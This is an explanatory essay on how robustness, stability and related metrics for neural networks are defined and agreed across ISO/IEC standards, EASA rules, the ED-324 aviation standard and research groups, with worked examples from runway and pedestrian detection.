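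The standard also defines sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. The notes separate this from stability by distinguishing noise, which the network should ignore, from informative changes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the picture, which it should react to. However, the note on sensitivity contradicts the definition. It describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when the input change is informative, which is presumably a slip for "more likely".

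The MLEAP Consortium applies "stability" to a model's *performance* instead, and one of its tasks was to check that performance is stable when the data are corrupted or noisy. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. With added noise it still gets 90 right, but ten pictures that were right are now wrong, and the ten that were wrong are now right. The network is stable in MLEAP's sense because its performance hasn't changed, but 20 of its labels have, so in ISO/IEC's sense it is unstable on a fifth of the pictures. For a car that follows a pedestrian through a series of noisy pictures, the changing labels could themselves be a hazard.

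The word "global" is also ambiguous. Researchers usually mean a condition on every pair of nearby inputs. No useful classifier can satisfy such a condition on its labels unless it is allowed to abstain. ISO/IEC use the word for any guarantee that holds over all possible inputs, and suggest defining valid ranges where the inputs have a physical meaning, as in collision avoidance. The ACAS Xu property about an aircraft directly ahead seems to fit the ISO/IEC meaning, although it doesn't compare inputs.

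### Evidence that meets one definition but not another

EASA's guidelines and ISO/IEC's documents differ less in the inputs they cover than the MLEAP Consortium's comparison suggests. According to the consortium, EASA's guidelines cover edge cases, outliers and adversarial inputs, while other documents, such as ISO/IEC's standards, may differ. An edge case is extreme in one respect, such as a very low sun, and a corner case is extreme in several at once. Testers following ISO/IEC's 2021 report specify edge cases, and the report lists outliers and adversarial examples among the features of test data that can affect robustness. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard covers conditions that change "naturally or adversarially".

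ISO/IEC's 2023 method and EASA's list still differ on inputs outside the stated conditions. The ISO/IEC method works within a domain, a set of inputs that engineers describe by their attributes. In one example, a system for capturing faces needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, usually with more than 70 per cent of the face visible. A proof about this domain doesn't apply to someone whose mask and hat hide too much of the face. EASA's list includes out-of-distribution inputs, so an applicant would also have to show what the system does with an image of that person.

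An applicant with a network that detects runways might therefore get different verdicts on the same evidence:

| Evidence | Stability under ISO/IEC's 2023 standard | Robustness on EASA's list |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that rotating any of 1,000 test pictures by up to 5° leaves the label unchanged | Passes, for those pictures | Insufficient, because it omits outliers and unfamiliar inputs |
| Trials on 500 odd scenes, such as runways under snow, with 98 per cent correct answers | Fails, because trials aren't a proof | Passes for such scenes, if 98 per cent is enough |
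| A proof that the network stops giving answers as snow builds up | Fails, because the output changes | Supports the claim that the network handles unfamiliar inputs safely |

The last row is the most awkward, because abstaining may be the safest thing the network can do. To satisfy both texts, an engineer has to exclude heavy snow from the domain for the stability proof and show separately that the network abstains in heavy snow.

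A bounded domain can still be too large to test in full. ISO/IEC call a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects, and give the set of 8-bit colour pictures with n pixels as an example. There are at most 256³ⁿ such pictures, or about 10⁵⁶⁶⁴ when each is 28 by 28 pixels.

### European aviation rules in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. Its 2024 concept paper gives applicants objectives to work with, but EASA does not consider it definitive or detailed guidance. EASA then proposed rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. The notice responds to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so it brings the Act's robustness requirement into aviation.

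The proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

A second proposal will apply the general framework to each field of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date, and in September Ryan still described it as a future step. According to EASA's terms of reference, the proposal will affect rules for aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone airspace and aerodromes, among others. Until it takes effect, applicants have a general framework but no rule linking it to a particular kind of approval.

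EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. Reinforcement learners and rule-based systems may not have a labelled data set, so metrics that EASA and applicants agree on for image classifiers may not apply to them.

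Several of the bodies involved work together. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists ISO/IEC's AI committee, its European counterpart and the joint aviation committee among the groups EASA works with, and gives 2024 to 2027 as the period for consolidating the framework. The European committee also helped ISO/IEC with the 2023 standard. This cooperation should bring the definitions closer together over time, but it hasn't yet.

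### The joint aviation standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for American and European industry, formed a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. Its main document will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two organizations' slides for a technical meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the seventh draft.

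The committee starts from the problem that nobody can trace a network's weights to what the system has to do. Its draft groups one or more trained models and the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent" that engineers assure as a unit. Existing standards still apply to the surrounding system. The number and strictness of the draft's objectives depend on how a failure would affect safety.

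The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes anything more critical than level C. Conventional software at level C needs only statement coverage, not MC/DC, so the committee can publish the standard without having found a replacement for MC/DC. But applicants can't use the standard for a network whose failure could by itself cause a catastrophic accident.

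The slides describe a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, like any other software. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that safety in machine learning "is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A perception network always makes some errors, so "correct" can only mean that its error rate stays below a threshold. The slides leave performance requirements to the system level, where engineers have to derive the threshold from a hazard analysis.

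The standard, ED-324, is running late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comments from August to mid-September. At that point the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases has also been delayed by about a year, to mid-2027. That delay may matter as much, because worked examples would show applicants what evidence is likely to satisfy an objective.

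The committee has found it easier to agree on vocabulary. In December 2024 it issued a taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which expressly excludes guidance, objectives and safety considerations. EUROCAE's page still loosely describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but the models in the draft's scope don't change after training, and they give the same output for the same input if the computer performs the operations in the same order.

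The slides present the committee's views, not the FAA's. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA also favoured small steps and industry standards, and distinguished systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. It set no pass marks for neural networks.

### Fixed metrics and thresholds

A regulator could prescribe one metric and one pass mark for everybody. Applicants would know the target in advance, auditors could check the result quickly, and buyers could compare products.

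In April 2024 the US road safety regulator issued a rule on automatic emergency braking that sets tests for whole vehicles. A car drives towards another vehicle or a pedestrian dummy at set speeds and has to avoid hitting it. Manufacturers certify their own cars. The metric is close to the harm it is meant to prevent, and it applies whether or not a neural network decides when to brake. But the tests cover few scenes, so a car could pass them all and still fail to detect people who look nothing like the dummies.

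Fixed metrics work less well for a component. The MLEAP Consortium found no method of assessing data that fits every problem. It also warns about measures that developers use to predict how well a network will do on new data. Some of these depend on the size of the weights and can be *negatively* correlated with actual performance, so a rule that prescribed one could favour the worse network.

Even a familiar metric can be a poor one to settle on. MLEAP's target for transcribing air traffic control instructions was a word error rate of 10 per cent. A transcript that gets one word wrong in a ten-word instruction meets this target, even if that word is part of the altitude.

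### Objectives with metrics chosen by the applicant

At present EASA sets objectives and lets applicants propose how to meet them. It suggests means of compliance in its concept paper where possible, and plans to fill the gaps from research, certification projects and industry standards. EASA can apply this material to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with an issue that existing rules don't cover.

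EASA (2026) gave aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific a similar recommendation at a conference in September. It suggested asking applicants, for example, whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. It proposed common questions and terminology but did not ask other countries to copy the European rules.

This method suits components as different as a speech recogniser and a runway detector. It also allows the amount of work to vary with the risk, which EASA considers essential. In one of EASA's examples, an AI-based tool that helps engineers may not need approval if someone independently checks everything it produces. The same reasoning would apply to a network verifier that outputs proofs for a simple program to check, since an authority could then concentrate on the checker.

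The obvious danger is that applicants choose the metrics on which their network happens to do well. Suppose an unsuitable network has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test. If the applicant can try ten metrics and report the best, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Results for the same network are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower but still well above 5 per cent. ISO/IEC's 2021 procedure makes this possible. If a system misses its robustness objectives, the developer returns to an earlier step and may "modify or add metrics". This can be justified, for example when the original metric turns out to be irrelevant, but the authority should know about the failed attempt, and the new metric needs fresh test data.

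Case-by-case decisions can also be inconsistent, so two companies with similar detectors may have to meet different requirements. Because certification projects are largely confidential, other companies can't learn from these decisions. The authority also needs enough expertise to recognize when a proposal is convenient for the company but inadequate.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any separate treatment for AI. It told Halldale that AI in aviation must meet "the same standards as any other system", and that systems are unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. If the association means that AI must provide the same evidence, this would exclude most neural networks, because their weights can't be traced to requirements. Requiring code coverage would also add little, because a single test can satisfy it. EASA agrees with the association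 if it means the same level of safety. The dispute is then over whether different evidence can demonstrate that level, and pilots have reason to be sceptical while the metrics are undecided.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Specialists from NASA, the FAA and industry have proposed judging systems by three "overarching properties" instead of a long list of objectives:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with the desired behaviour.
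- Correctness: the system does what the definition requires in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The emergency brake shows how intent, correctness and innocuity differ. Its specification requires the car to keep a minimum distance from objects whenever it is moving. A car that never moves satisfies this, so the specification fails on intent. A car that hits a pedestrian because the network failed to detect her fails on correctness. Leftover code that sometimes releases the brake would violate innocuity.

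These properties are attractive because they apply to any technology. An applicant could use MC/DC for ordinary code and another method for a neural network, as long as the argument supports all three properties. They also distinguish between kinds of omission. If nobody designed a detector to recognise deer, it has a fault of intent, which testing against its requirements won't reveal.

However, these properties are still hard to establish for neural networks. Engineers can't define the intended behaviour of a pedestrian detector for every picture, so they can't fully establish intent or correctness. Innocuity is even harder to establish. Structural coverage helps engineers find surplus code in an aircraft program, but most weights in a network influence most outputs, so engineers can't identify a surplus part. EASA includes the same problem among the challenges of machine learning, calling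 it the absence of "unintended behaviour".

The definitions of coverage, robustness and completeness are easy to agree on because they do not specify what evidence is needed. Two assessors could accept all three definitions and still disagree about whether a given network satisfies them. The properties are therefore more useful for organising an argument than for choosing its metrics.

### Shared languages and benchmarks

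Some disagreements come from imprecise wording, and a shared specification language can resolve them. In an ISO/IEC example, a network should still recognise a car when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. Rotation leaves empty corners, which one laboratory may fill with black and another by repeating the nearest pixels, so the network could pass in one and fail in the other. A formal description that both laboratories load into their tools would remove the difference. The annual competition for network verifiers already uses common file formats this way.

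A shared language doesn't ensure that a property is worth proving. ISO/IEC describe such properties as "proxy specifications" for changes in the environment. A 5-degree rotation stands in for a tilted camera, but it leaves out the blur that often comes with camera movement. Developers also improve their tools on benchmark problems, which may not be the problems that matter for safety.

### Consensus among researchers

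Expert groups can look for agreement before a regulator has to act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has held workshops on measuring the safety of automated road vehicles. A working group of the engineering association IEEE, with members from industry, universities and government, has published a shared view of what makes autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and underwater robots, hard to verify and which research is needed. The paper, *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), sets no agreed metrics and deliberately leaves out certification and the verification of AI itself.

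Engineers have traditionally treated robustness, like fault tolerance and transparency, as a general quality of the design. Leahy and colleagues agreed that engineers should translate it into specific, testable behaviour. Their example begins with a limit of one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million hours of such driving without an accident, during which the public would share the road with unverified cars. Engineers therefore have to derive requirements for the sensors, the planning software and the brakes, and check those first.

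It is much less clear how to show that the derived requirements are sufficient. In another example, a car must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. Detecting the person involves pixels, deciding to stop involves a choice of action, and braking involves forces. Engineers may be able to verify each step in its own terms, but Leahy and colleagues regard connecting the steps as an open research problem.

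They also call for an equivalent of code coverage for the models that an autonomous system uses to represent itself and its surroundings, though they don't propose a measure. A robot's map of a building, for instance, is data, not code, so running every line of the program does little to show whether the map is right.

Fallback behaviour is also unsettled. A monitor may detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but someone still has to decide whether the car should brake earlier, keep to safer roads or stop. The group orders its recommendations by how soon usable solutions are likely, but gives no dates.

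A roadmap takes little effort to agree on, and nobody is obliged to follow it. It can keep researchers from working toward conflicting goals, but a developer can't cite it as evidence that a network is safe.

### What makes a metric fit to agree on

Before regulators and developers adopt a metric, they need to know whether different laboratories would get the same result, whether a developer could raise the score without making the component safer, how the score relates to harm, and what it costs to measure. Common metrics do unevenly on these criteria:

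| Metric | Repeatable | Hard to game | Tied to harm | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Yes, with a fixed threshold and test set | No. Rescaling the weights can raise it | No | Yes |
| Pairwise coverage of operating conditions | Yes, with fixed ranges and labels | Partly. Wider ranges raise it | Indirectly, through the choice of conditions | Yes, apart from labelling |
| Share of test pictures with a robustness proof | Mostly, with a fixed radius, tool and time limit | Partly. A network that never changes its answer can score 100 per cent | Only if the proven changes matter in use and the label is right | Often not for large networks |
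| Missed pedestrians per encounter, weighted by use | Within sampling error | Fairly, if the tests are secret | Yes | Not for very low rates |

Agreeing on a formula for a metric does not guarantee repeatable results. ISO/IEC point out that robustness results can vary with the test data, and that methods involving expert judgement may not be reproducible. Results also vary by chance. If a network's true accuracy is 95 per cent, two laboratories that each test it on 100 random pictures could easily report 91 and 99 per cent. With 10,000 pictures each, their results would usually lie within half a percentage point of the true value. An agreed metric therefore has to include a sample size and a margin of error.

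Medical research has dealt with the gaming of tests for longer than machine learning has, and ISO/IEC refer developers who are writing a test protocol to the standard for clinical investigations. The protocol sets out the design and analysis before testing starts. A regulator could require the same for a neural network and have the applicant register the metric, the pass mark and the rules for excluding images, so that the applicant couldn't drop foggy images, for example, after seeing the results.

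A public set of test pictures makes results easy to repeat, but developers can train on it. Keeping the set secret makes it harder to exploit, but outsiders then cannot check the labels, and a developer who submits many versions of a network still gradually learns what is in it. One compromise is to publish the procedure for collecting and labelling pictures and have an independent laboratory draw a new sample for each application. This costs more than reusing a fixed set, especially for rare conditions such as snow at night.

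It is probably easier to agree on a measurement procedure than on a common pass mark. A pedestrian detector that backs up a radar can safely miss more pedestrians than one that works alone, so each system's pass mark has to come from its own hazard analysis. But the developers of both detectors can count misses in the same way, over the same distances and with the same margin of error, and a regulator could then compare their figures.
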